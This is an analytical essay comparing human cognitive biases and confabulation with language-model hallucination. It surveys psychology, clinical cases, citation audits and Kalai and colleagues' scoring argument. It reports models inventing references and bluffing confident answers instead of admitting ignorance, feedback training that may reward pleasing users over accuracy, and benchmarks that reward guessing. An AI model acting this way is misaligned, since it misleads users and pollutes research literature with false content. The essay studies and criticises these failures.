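# Human Cognitive Biases and Language-Model Hallucination: How Far the Parallel Holds and What Each Teaches About the Other

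## The two kinds of error and the claim that they resemble each other

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated norm such as logic, probability or the facts. In computer science, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, presents as true. Psychologists have studied cognitive biases for more than half a century. Hallucination became a public worry only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and within months some researchers were arguing that the two kinds of error resemble each other and that progress on one would bring progress on the other.

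In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe a driver who sees a car overturned by the roadside and for a while thinks accidents are more likely, though one wreck is almost no evidence about the accident rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a similarly plain example of a model error in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

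In both kinds of error, a person or model gives a plausible answer without the evidence to support it. Whether the similarity extends beyond this depends on how each error comes about.

### Shortcuts in human judgement

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works but fails in predictable ways. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example that people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This is sensible because distant things generally look blurrier, but it makes objects seem too far away in haze and too near in very clear air.

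Their best-known example of a heuristic in reasoning is Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. Asked whether Steve is more likely to be a farmer or a librarian, people judge by how closely the description fits their picture of each job and neglect that farmers far outnumber librarians. In an experiment that measured this neglect, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each sketch described an engineer. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change a probability, the odds on "engineer" should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high with 70 engineers as with 30, whatever the sketch contained. Yet both sets of participants gave practically the same answers,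 and both estimated 50% even for a sketch written to be uninformative. With no sketch, people correctly answered 70% and 30%, so they could use the proportions but stopped doing so when given a sketch.

The overturned car involves another heuristic, availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Common things usually come to mind more easily, but vividness, recency and the way memory is organised also help recall. For example, r is more often the third letter of an English word than the first, but most people think the opposite because it is easier to search memory by first letter.

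There are two main accounts of why such biases exist. One, associated with Tversky and Kahneman, holds that the mind relies on fast rules that are flawed guides to probability, and that the flaws show up even when people try hard. In one of their demonstrations, people watched a wheel of fortune land on an arbitrary number, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

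Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, defend the other account. A mind has limited time, memory and processing power, so they judge a strategy against the others that the same mind could run. Exact calculation is often out of reach, and a shortcut that is sometimes wrong may be the best use of those resources. Some apparent biases may also reflect a mismatch between the laboratory task and the environment in which the strategy normally works. Lieder and Griffiths note that researchers have explained the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is "due" after a run of red, in this way.

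Which of these accounts is right matters for any comparison with machines. If a human bias comes from economising on attention and memory, a model that makes the same error under different limits may be making it for a different reason.

### How a language model arrives at a false statement

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. A hundred-word answer takes a hundred or more of these rounds. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "Adam Kalai was born on", a model without the fact may spread the probability over many dates, so a random draw produces a plausible date, often a different one each time. Each round also builds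 on the tokens already chosen, so an early mistake can compound, as Barros (2025) points out in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*.

The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that govern its computations, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. During post-training, they adjust the weights further to make the model behave as an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer.

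A model in use can therefore get a fact from two places, its weights and its prompt. The weights hold whatever training left there, in a form nobody can simply look up, and they normally stay fixed during a conversation. The prompt includes the question, the conversation so far, and any documents that the user or a search tool has supplied. A question about Kalai's birthday contains no clue to the date, so unless a search tool adds one to the prompt, the answer has to come from the weights. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", where the prompt contains everything needed. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. Kalai and colleagues call an error intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the prompt, and extrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the training data or the outside world.

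*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao et al., 2025) contrasts a model that misspells the command "print" with one that confidently uses a function that does not exist in the software library at hand. Only the second is a hallucination. It is also a fabrication because it invents a specific thing. Made-up references, quotations and events are fabrications too. Researchers dispute the word "hallucination" because a hallucinating person perceives something and a model does not. Hallucinations have become less common but still occur. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for an unreleased Google model on a benchmark of factual questions, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

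### A mirror, or a different process

In their 2023 article *Both humans and AI hallucinate — but not in the same way*, Sarah Bentley and Claire Naughtin of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argued that the two kinds of error resemble each other. People, they wrote, take in only part of what reaches their senses and remember only a fraction of that, so the brain uses learnt associations to fill the gaps and guesses the rest. A language model also fills gaps, by predicting the most likely next word from associations it acquired in training. In their view, the fallibility of models therefore "holds up a mirror to our own". Because people supply the training data and the feedback, they added, human and machine failings are connected, "so fixing one will help fix the other".

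Bentley and Naughtin accept that people and models err for different reasons: a model is not trying to save mental effort and, in their view, does not understand what it produces. Their argument for a shared remedy rests mostly on the causal link between people and models, not on a resemblance. Biased text can produce a biased model even if people and models err in entirely different ways, and correcting the text does not make the people who wrote it less biased. One of their examples is software that detects inconsistencies in clinicians' decisions and alerts them. This may well help, but the software does not need to share the clinicians' weaknesses to do it.

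Later authors have stated the resemblance more boldly. Barros proposes, from theory rather than experiments, that hallucination comes with any intelligence that predicts from incomplete data, and that reducing it in machines may shed light on human thought. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) likens model hallucinations to optical illusions, as by-products of the machinery that makes the system work. This is probably true, but it is general enough to cover many very different things. A straight line fitted to scattered measurements also fills gaps by prediction and is sometimes wrong, but we wouldn't expect to learn about false memories from it.

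The psychologist Gary Marcus rejects the comparison. In *Humans versus Machines*, he lists reasons why people say untrue things: they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs, or suffer from mental disorders. He argues that model errors come from "a different underlying process". A model reconstructs which words are likely in a context, and this process produces both true and false statements. The model cannot tell truth from falsehood, has no reliable means of reasoning, and never checks its facts. It would make some errors even if its training data were perfect.

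Kalai and colleagues agree with that last point and offer a mathematical argument for it. The rest of the objection is weaker than it looks. Human heuristics also produce true and false outputs through one process, so sharing a process does little to separate models from people. The rule that misjudges distance in haze is the same one that judges it correctly on most days. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues note, so that doesn't settle the matter either. They also cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot tell true from false. The claims about reasoning and checking are also dated. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) point to AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous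 question in the mathematics of fluids.

The demand for evidence about process is the part of Marcus's objection that survives, and it applies both to claims that models resemble humans and to claims that they don't. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) warns both against crediting models with human-like capacities without sufficient evidence and against a prejudice toward denying them those capacities. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, finds this second prejudice in several standard arguments that artificial neural networks work nothing like human minds.

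### How easily the labels stick

In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) tried to make the comparison useful by replacing the word "hallucination" with six terms from psychology. They hoped that more specific terms would point to targeted remedies.

| Label | In people | In language models | Example from Berberette and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source amnesia | Recalling a fact but not its origin | Producing content without its origin | LLaMA-2 cites a non-existent paper |
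| Availability heuristic | Judging by what comes easily to mind | Drawing on what training text often repeats | GPT-3 assumes that a nurse is a woman |
| Recency effect | Giving recent information more weight | Pleasing users and favouring recent interactions | GPT-4 fails in June 2023 on a question it answered correctly in March |
| Cognitive dissonance | Tension between conflicting beliefs | Conflicting patterns in the training data | LLaMA-2 describes pit bulls as both easy and hard to train |
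| Suggestibility | Absorbing false suggestions into a memory | Absorbing false information from the prompt | Bard abandons a correct calculus answer after a misleading challenge |
| Confabulation | Producing false memories with no intent to deceive | Giving a confident but misleading answer to the prompt | ChatGPT wrongly denies that a technical paper contains a certain formula |

The recency effect shows how loose the parallel between human bias and model error can be. In people, it is the tendency to remember the last items heard in a list better, probably because those items are still in short-term memory. Berberette and colleagues instead argue that raters may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so training on those preferences could teach a model to please at the expense of accuracy. That is a real concern, but it does not involve the order of information. Their evidence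 is that GPT-4 correctly identified 17077 as a prime number in March 2023 and got it wrong in June. OpenAI had not disclosed what changed between those dates, and a question about a prime number gives raters no existing belief to confirm. Berberette and colleagues themselves call the link to recency speculation.

A better match is the effect of position, which matters for both people and models. A United Nations University article on human and AI mistakes describes models that retrieve material from the beginning and end of a long document more reliably than material from the middle.

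A subtler fault of the availability label is that it covers two nearly opposite errors. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people misjudge frequency when it doesn't match ease of recall, as with the letter r. Models are said to go wrong by following frequency in the training text too closely.

### Four questions for each comparison

Matching outputs are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Lieder and Griffiths note that infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given behaviour. With language models, copying is always a possible explanation, because they are trained on human writing that contains many human mistakes. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) lists the repetition of widespread misconceptions as a distinct type of model error, and a model that repeats a popular myth need not share whatever led people to believe it. Famous psychological tests are especially prone to this problem,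 because the training text may include both the test and discussion of it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a test that is valid for people may rest on assumptions that fail for a system able to memorise or exploit shortcuts.

Even among models, the same wrong answer can have different causes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates false answers given because the model lacks the fact from those given even though the model can produce the fact when asked again, in different words or the same ones. A collection of resemblances is also a biased sample, because it leaves out the errors that have no human counterpart, and these persist in the best systems. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture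 that have no steam rising from them. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when the score required consistent success across closely related prompts.

The two kinds of error may be alike in four ways. The output may be alike, if people and models give the same wrong answer. The triggering conditions may be alike, if the same change to the task makes the error more or less frequent in both. This is stronger evidence than a shared wrong answer, because there is no particular reason to expect the frequency of a copied answer to change as the human error's does. The mechanism may be alike, if the steps that lead to the answer correspond. Showing this requires evidence about what happens inside the person and inside the model. Or the remedy may be alike, if what reduces the error in one also reduces it in the other.

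Two errors can be alike in some of these respects and not in others. The position effect in long documents resembles the human one in its output and at least partly in its conditions. The mechanism differs, because a person's memory of a list fades while the text of a prompt stays available to the model throughout. The United Nations University reports that training models on more examples of retrieval from long texts evens out their performance, a remedy with no obvious connection to the psychology of memory.

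Berberette and colleagues cite two techniques that reduce hallucination by having a model review or question its own answer, and compare them to metacognition, a person's judgement of their own knowledge and thinking. They say they do not know whether the inventors had psychology in mind. If the inventors did not, people noticed the resemblance only afterwards, and the techniques do not show that the study of human error has helped reduce hallucination.

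## Patients who invent memories and models that invent references

Some people with brain damage give detailed false accounts of their own lives and believe what they say. This is called confabulation. Doctors know it best from Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory in an otherwise alert person, caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. Several researchers have likened confabulation to a language model citing a paper that nobody wrote.

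### A patient who thought it was 1976

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a man of 61 who drank a bottle of whisky a day and whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. In the early 2000s, C gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there two days. He said his brother had emigrated, though the brother visited him every week. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had done that job 30 years earlier. His IQ was 90, not far below the 101 that a reading test suggested he had before the illness. His memory was far worse, and he scored at the 1st percentile when retelling a story after a delay.

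C's false answers were mostly about himself. On a confabulation questionnaire, he scored 11 for events in his life and 9 for where and when he was, while healthy people of his age scored 0 on both. On general knowledge he scored 2, and the healthy people averaged 5. An earlier patient of Kopelman's, however, did confabulate about general knowledge.

Most confabulations sound reasonable. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, quote a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who was asked how her illness began. She said she had a sore throat, so she couldn't go to school, and her mother called the doctor. The answer sounds plausible unless you know that she was 67. Patients typically mistake a habit or a repeated event for something that happened on one particular occasion. In the studies Dalla Barba and La Corte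 review, bizarre stories made up less than 5% of confabulations.

Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which answer a question, from spontaneous ones, which come without prompting. Kopelman reports that the spontaneous kind usually fades within three years, often leaving only the provoked kind. While it lasts, patients may act on it. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after a burst aneurysm and believed that she worked there. She kept walking out of her therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see.

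### Why patients confabulate

The simplest explanation is that patients fill a gap in memory, perhaps to avoid the embarrassment of having no answer. Schnider accepts this for some provoked confabulations. But a gap alone cannot explain confabulation, because other patients with equally severe amnesia do not confabulate. Embarrassment also does not explain why the psychiatrist left the room.

A second account attributes confabulation to poor source monitoring, the ability to keep track of where a memory or piece of information came from. Someone who loses track may mistake something they imagined or talked about for something that happened. Schnider objects that laboratory tests of source monitoring, which demand conscious effort, have failed to distinguish confabulating patients from other patients. A clinical trial, *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after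 brain injury*, gives the account some support. Patients improved only after treatment, when they could also tell whether they had seen, heard or imagined something and whether it came from the therapist or from themselves. The trial was small, and it doesn't show whether better source monitoring reduced the confabulation or the two simply improved together.

Schnider's own account concerns an earlier step. Memories come to mind all the time, and many have nothing to do with the present. He proposes that the brain has a filter that marks the irrelevant ones, and that patients like the psychiatrist have lost it. His group tests the filter by showing people a long series of pictures and asking them to point out any that have already appeared. They then see the same pictures again, and this time must point out only those repeated within the second run. Every picture now looks familiar, so familiarity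 is no help. Healthy people still make very few mistakes, and amnesic patients who don't confabulate do about as well as they did in the first run. Patients who confuse reality increasingly insist that they have already seen a picture in the current run when they saw it only in the earlier one. When a patient's performance on this test recovers, the confabulations and the disorientation stop too.

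Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that the filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, before the person recognises what it shows. If so, a patient's false idea already feels current by the time the patient can reflect on it. These patients have damage to the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, or to regions directly connected to it.

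Schnider limits the theory to patients who act on their confabulations. Only a fairly small proportion of patients who merely give false answers to questions fail his test. That is a problem for the comparison with machines, because false answers are the form of confabulation that most resembles a chatbot's errors, and the filter explains them least.

### References that never existed

Berberette and colleagues asked the language model LLaMA-2 to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead organic matter, and it gave a short description. When they asked for a citation, it named a paper that does not exist and then summarised it.

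Berberette and colleagues call this source amnesia rather than confabulation, but a person with source amnesia once had a source and lost it. A model's weights blend many texts, and ordinary training doesn't record what each one contributed. There may never have been a single paper behind the description. A request for a citation still makes the model likely to produce authors' names, a plausible title, a journal and a year. Training can also reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

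Newer systems also invent references, and experts can miss them. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, about using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew about hallucination and checked the references, but the journal's editor queried one that turned out to be a nonexistent paper the chatbot had added.

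This case bears on whether invented references are like provoked confabulations. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) put 3,030 questions to ten models without asking for references and got no formal citations. He concludes that the prompt induces the fabrication. But Topaz had asked only for better prose. Perhaps the references already in a manuscript are enough to prompt a model to add another. If so, almost anything in a prompt can "provoke" a model, and the clinical distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation loses most of its use.

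When Naser did ask for references, he gave the ten models no search tool. He looked up nearly 70,000 citations in three databases and found no confirmed match for 11.4% of those from the best model, GPT-5-mini, and 56.8% of those from the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5. The strict matching rule inflates these rates, since more than half of the unmatched references were probably real papers with some details wrong. Under a looser rule, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%. None of the models was among the strongest available by late 2026.

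Web search makes invented references less common but does not eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten search-equipped systems cited and found that 3% to 13% had probably never existed.

Many invented references end up in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four collections of papers and measured how far the share with untraceable titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. They estimate that papers added to these collections in 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. In August of that year, invented references accounted for 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts social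 science papers, most of them not peer-reviewed.

Topaz's own audit of PubMed Central found a much lower rate of 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, up from about 4 in 2023. At roughly 51 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' rate equals nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, more than twenty times as many. The different methods probably explain much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues infer a total from the rise in untraceable titles, while Topaz's team checked references one at a time and tried to separate inventions from typing errors and shortened titles. Both teams found a steep rise, but the true level remains uncertain.

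### How far the patient and the model match

The invented memories and references are both plausible, and both tend to consist of real pieces in the wrong arrangement. C's job, wife and brother were all real, and Naser classed 31% of the unmatched references as corrupted versions of real titles.

Patients and models also make errors under somewhat similar conditions, most often where they have the least to draw on. C scored full marks for facts about his childhood and zero for recent ones, and he filled the recent past with material from the distant past. Every model Naser tested did worse when asked for recent papers than for classic ones. The models also did worse in structural engineering than in AI research, which probably made up far more of their training data.

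The differences are at least as large. C misremembered his own life but did well on general knowledge, whereas models have no life to misremember and invent references, which are general knowledge. The psychiatrist also held on to one false belief, whereas a model's answers often change from one run to the next. Of the references that a model gave in at least two of Naser's three runs, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave in only one.

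### Hallucination, confabulation or neither

The arguments for renaming these errors come mostly from medicine. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object that "hallucination" implies that a model can perceive and is conscious, and they see no evidence of consciousness. They prefer "confabulation", which means giving incorrect details without recognising that they are incorrect. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that this word is less stigmatising for people with mental illness, and that healthy people also confabulate, for example by embellishing a story without noticing.

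One objection to "confabulation" is that the term carries assumptions of its own. Smith and colleagues say that it implies no consciousness or subjective experience, but their table defines it as producing a false memory without intending to deceive. That definition applies only to someone who remembers and could have intended to deceive. The psychiatrist's confabulation also involved a belief strong enough to act on, and fluent text is poor evidence that a model holds such a belief.

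Smith and colleagues hope the new word will also guide engineering. They associate confabulation with damage to the right half of the brain, and compare language models to an unsupervised left half and human oversight to the missing right half. Schnider's evidence points to the orbitofrontal cortex rather than one side of the brain. In any case, people don't need a theory of the hemispheres to see that a model's output needs checking.

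Technical researchers have adopted the word "confabulation" but don't agree on what it means. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to pick each token. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses it for a wrong answer that persists whatever one changes when questioning the model. These definitions are nearly opposite, so readers need to check which one a technical paper uses.

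Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true (*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Scientific American). Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" because none of them helps us understand the mistakes. "Confabulation" seems better than "hallucination" for an invented reference, mainly because it drops one false implication, but it doesn't explain the error.

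### Two disorders and two kinds of machine

The psychiatrists' comparison is most detailed in de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*. They pair confabulation with the errors of language models, and hallucination with those of speech-recognition software such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recordings into text. The main entries in their table of parallels are these:

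| | Confabulation in people | Errors of language models | Hallucinated voices in people | Errors of speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | False or distorted memories fill gaps | Factual errors and inventions in text | Hearing sounds with no outside source | Inserting words that nobody spoke |
| Causes | Memory gaps, poor executive control, failed source monitoring | Missing or biased training data, ambiguous prompts | Excessive expectation, sensory deprivation, noise | Noise, unclear speech, silence |
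| Check on truth | "Honest lying", with no awareness of the error | No built-in fact-checking | Inner experience mistaken for an outside voice | Noise interpreted as signal |
| Repetition | Not typical | Not typical | Recurring insults, commands and themes | Repeated words |
| Remedies | Outside feedback, questioning plausibility | Retrieval, fact-checking, comparison with other models | Therapy, antipsychotic drugs, checking with others | Better signal processing, calibrated confidence |

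De Boer and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for speech recognition because that software takes input from the outside world and can get it wrong. Whisper sometimes produces words that are not in a recording, especially when the recording contains silence or unclear speech. People who hear voices are likewise more prone to hear words in ambiguous sounds, and hearing loss raises the risk of hallucinations. The content can also be similar: De Boer and colleagues cite a finding that 38% of Whisper's hallucinations contained explicit harm, such as violence or offensive stereotypes, and the voices that patients hear are often threatening. The researchers attribute the software's violent phrases to patterns in its training data, not to any sense of threat, and they stress that Whisper does not hear anything.

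They are just as careful about language models. They write that the likeness to human confabulation lies mainly in observable behaviour "rather than shared cognitive architecture", since language models have no memory of personal episodes and no conscious self. They also look for common ground in prediction, describing brains and models as systems that draw inferences under uncertainty, but that likeness is as broad as the one Barros proposes.

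*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) goes much further and calls the parallel with Korsakoff's syndrome formal rather than metaphorical. It attributes the human error to damage in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. But Schnider reports that confabulating patients often have no such damage. Dalla Barba and La Corte, who disagree with him about much else, argue that patients need at least a partly working hippocampus to confabulate. The claimed formal parallel therefore depends on an explanation that specialists on both sides reject.

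### Did therapy supply the remedy?

De Boer and colleagues also propose that psychiatry can help to fix models. In cognitive behavioural therapy, people who hear voices practise reality testing by asking themselves whether what they hear makes sense and whether others hear it too. For models, De Boer and colleagues suggest equivalents such as reasoning step by step and re-examining the answer, estimating uncertainty, retrieving documents to support the answer, and having several models criticise one another.

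They offer no evidence that clinical practice inspired the techniques. The techniques already existed, since the works they cite for estimating uncertainty and for debate between models date from 2024 and 2025, and neither they nor Smith and colleagues name an engineer who started from clinical practice. The proposal also fits poorly with their own distinction, because the therapy they describe is mainly for hallucinations, and they have just argued that language models do not hallucinate.

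Semantic entropy, one of the uncertainty measures they mention, shows how loosely the comparison fits. Software asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If three attempts give three different birthdays, as in the test by Kalai and colleagues, the result is log 3, or about 1.1. If all three agree, it is 0. A high value is a sign that the model is guessing. But the measure only compares the model's answers with each other, so a consistent error also scores 0, as the psychiatrist's presumably would have if she had been asked three times where she worked.

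Asking whether others agree has a closer counterpart in comparing the output of several models, which works fairly well. In Naser's study, 95.6% of the references that at least three models produced independently were real, compared with 16.5% of those that only one model gave. Checking directly against the outside world also works. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool that tests whether a web address works, its share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool is 83 lines of code and has no obvious origin in psychiatry. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged as false. Rao and colleagues attribute this to poor tool use, though it resembles a patient who cannot be talked out of a belief.

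In the other direction, de Boer and colleagues note that models make fewer errors when they get more computation to check an answer, and suggest that sleep and lower stress might similarly help patients catch their own errors. They acknowledge that psychiatrists already recommend both. Their new suggestion, which they have not yet tested, is that these measures directly strengthen error-checking.

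A fairer test would give people and models matching tasks and see whether the same changes help or hurt both. Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose one in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*. They plan to give people misleading or ambiguous memory cues, run parallel tasks on language models, and compare the errors. They expect vaguer prompts to make models confabulate more, but the paper is a thesis proposal and reports no results.

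## Guessing when a blank answer earns nothing

The psychiatrist who walked out of therapy to see her patients did not know she was wrong, but a student who bluffs in an exam knows the answer is a guess and writes it down because it might earn a mark. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep hallucinating for much the same reason, since the tests developers use to compare models reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument and tests a proposed remedy on newer models.

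### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student whose chance of being right is *p* can expect *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* points from answering and 0 from a blank. So answering is never worse than leaving a blank, and it is better whenever the student has any chance of being right.

Now suppose the student loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The student can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering. This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so the student should answer only when their confidence is above *t*.

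With *t* = 0.5, the penalty for an error is 1 point. A student who is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and should answer. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. The same student can expect 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points and should leave a blank, while one who is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty of 3 as 2.) Awarding *t* points for a blank and none for an error creates the same incentive.

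Kalai and colleagues list several real exams that work this way: India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the American SAT. India's medical entrance exam, NEET, gives 4 marks for a right answer and takes 1 away for a wrong one, so the threshold for answering is 20%. Each question has four options, so even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right and is worth making. The AMC 12, a mathematics contest with five options per question, gives 6 points for a right answer and 1.5 for a blank, so the threshold is 25%, just above the 20% chance that a blind guess is right.

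Cautious students leave questions blank even when a guess would raise their expected score. Critics have long complained that penalty scoring therefore measures willingness to take risks as well as knowledge.

People also claim knowledge they lack when no marks are at stake, which a scoring rule cannot explain. Psychologists call this overclaiming, and they measure it by mixing invented terms into a list of real ones and asking people which they know. In 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning reported that people who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim familiarity with invented terms such as "pre-rated stocks", regardless of how much they actually knew. In a further experiment, warning people that some terms were fictitious did not weaken the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming. Some people may have been bluffing, but others probably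 mistook a general sense of expertise for knowledge of the term.

Models also guess when asked about obscure abbreviations. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three gave wrong answers rather than responding "I don't know."

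### Why pretraining produces false statements

The mathematical part of the argument concerns pretraining, before the model becomes an assistant. It assumes that every statement in the training text is true and shows that a model fitted to that text will still produce false statements.

The proof uses the language model as a judge of statements. Take a collection of plausible statements, of which *V* are valid and *E* are errors. Make a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the language, and half are errors picked at random. Treat the model as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/*E*, and as rejecting it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

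error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate as a judge) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *δ* is a measure of poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements really occur. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

Both kinds of misjudgement lead to false output. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice the error's 1/(2*E*) share of the test, so it sometimes generates the error. If the model rejects valid statements, calibration still requires the total probability of everything it rejects to be about right. Each valid statement in that group has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so together they account for only a little of the total, and errors make up the rest.

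Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. That includes the true date, which makes up half the test, so the model fails half the test. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model picking dates at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%.

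*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave a first estimate of how often a model will be this ignorant about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The later work extends the estimate to models that receive questions and can decline them. Both use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, there are probably many more that didn't appear at all, and the share of one-off items is an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

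The exact bound is a little lower. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*, where *s* is the share of one-off facts and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays, *E* is 364. With perfect calibration, the corrections lower the 20% bound to about 19% for a billion examples and about 8% for a million, so the bound is much weaker for small collections of facts. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can come close to the bound, and report that follow-up experiments largely support the link between one-off facts and hallucination.

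The theorem fits some errors better than others. Capital cities appear often in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. But published papers also tend to appear repeatedly, in reference lists, on authors' web pages and in databases, and models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, facts that appear only once in the training text explain the birthday example but not invented references, the best-known kind of fabrication.

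The theorem also doesn't show that a finished assistant must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. It would predict ordinary text poorly, but an assistant doesn't have to predict text well. Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure, so there must be another reason why hallucinations remain afterward.

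### What the leaderboards reward

Kalai and colleagues offer the one-point test as the explanation. They examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user may earn 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors may earn 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and which model to release. A method that makes a model more likely to answer "I don't know" can lower its headline score.

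Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when told always to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

o4-mini is more accurate, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. The last column suggests that the two models have about the same knowledge and differ mainly in how often they guess.

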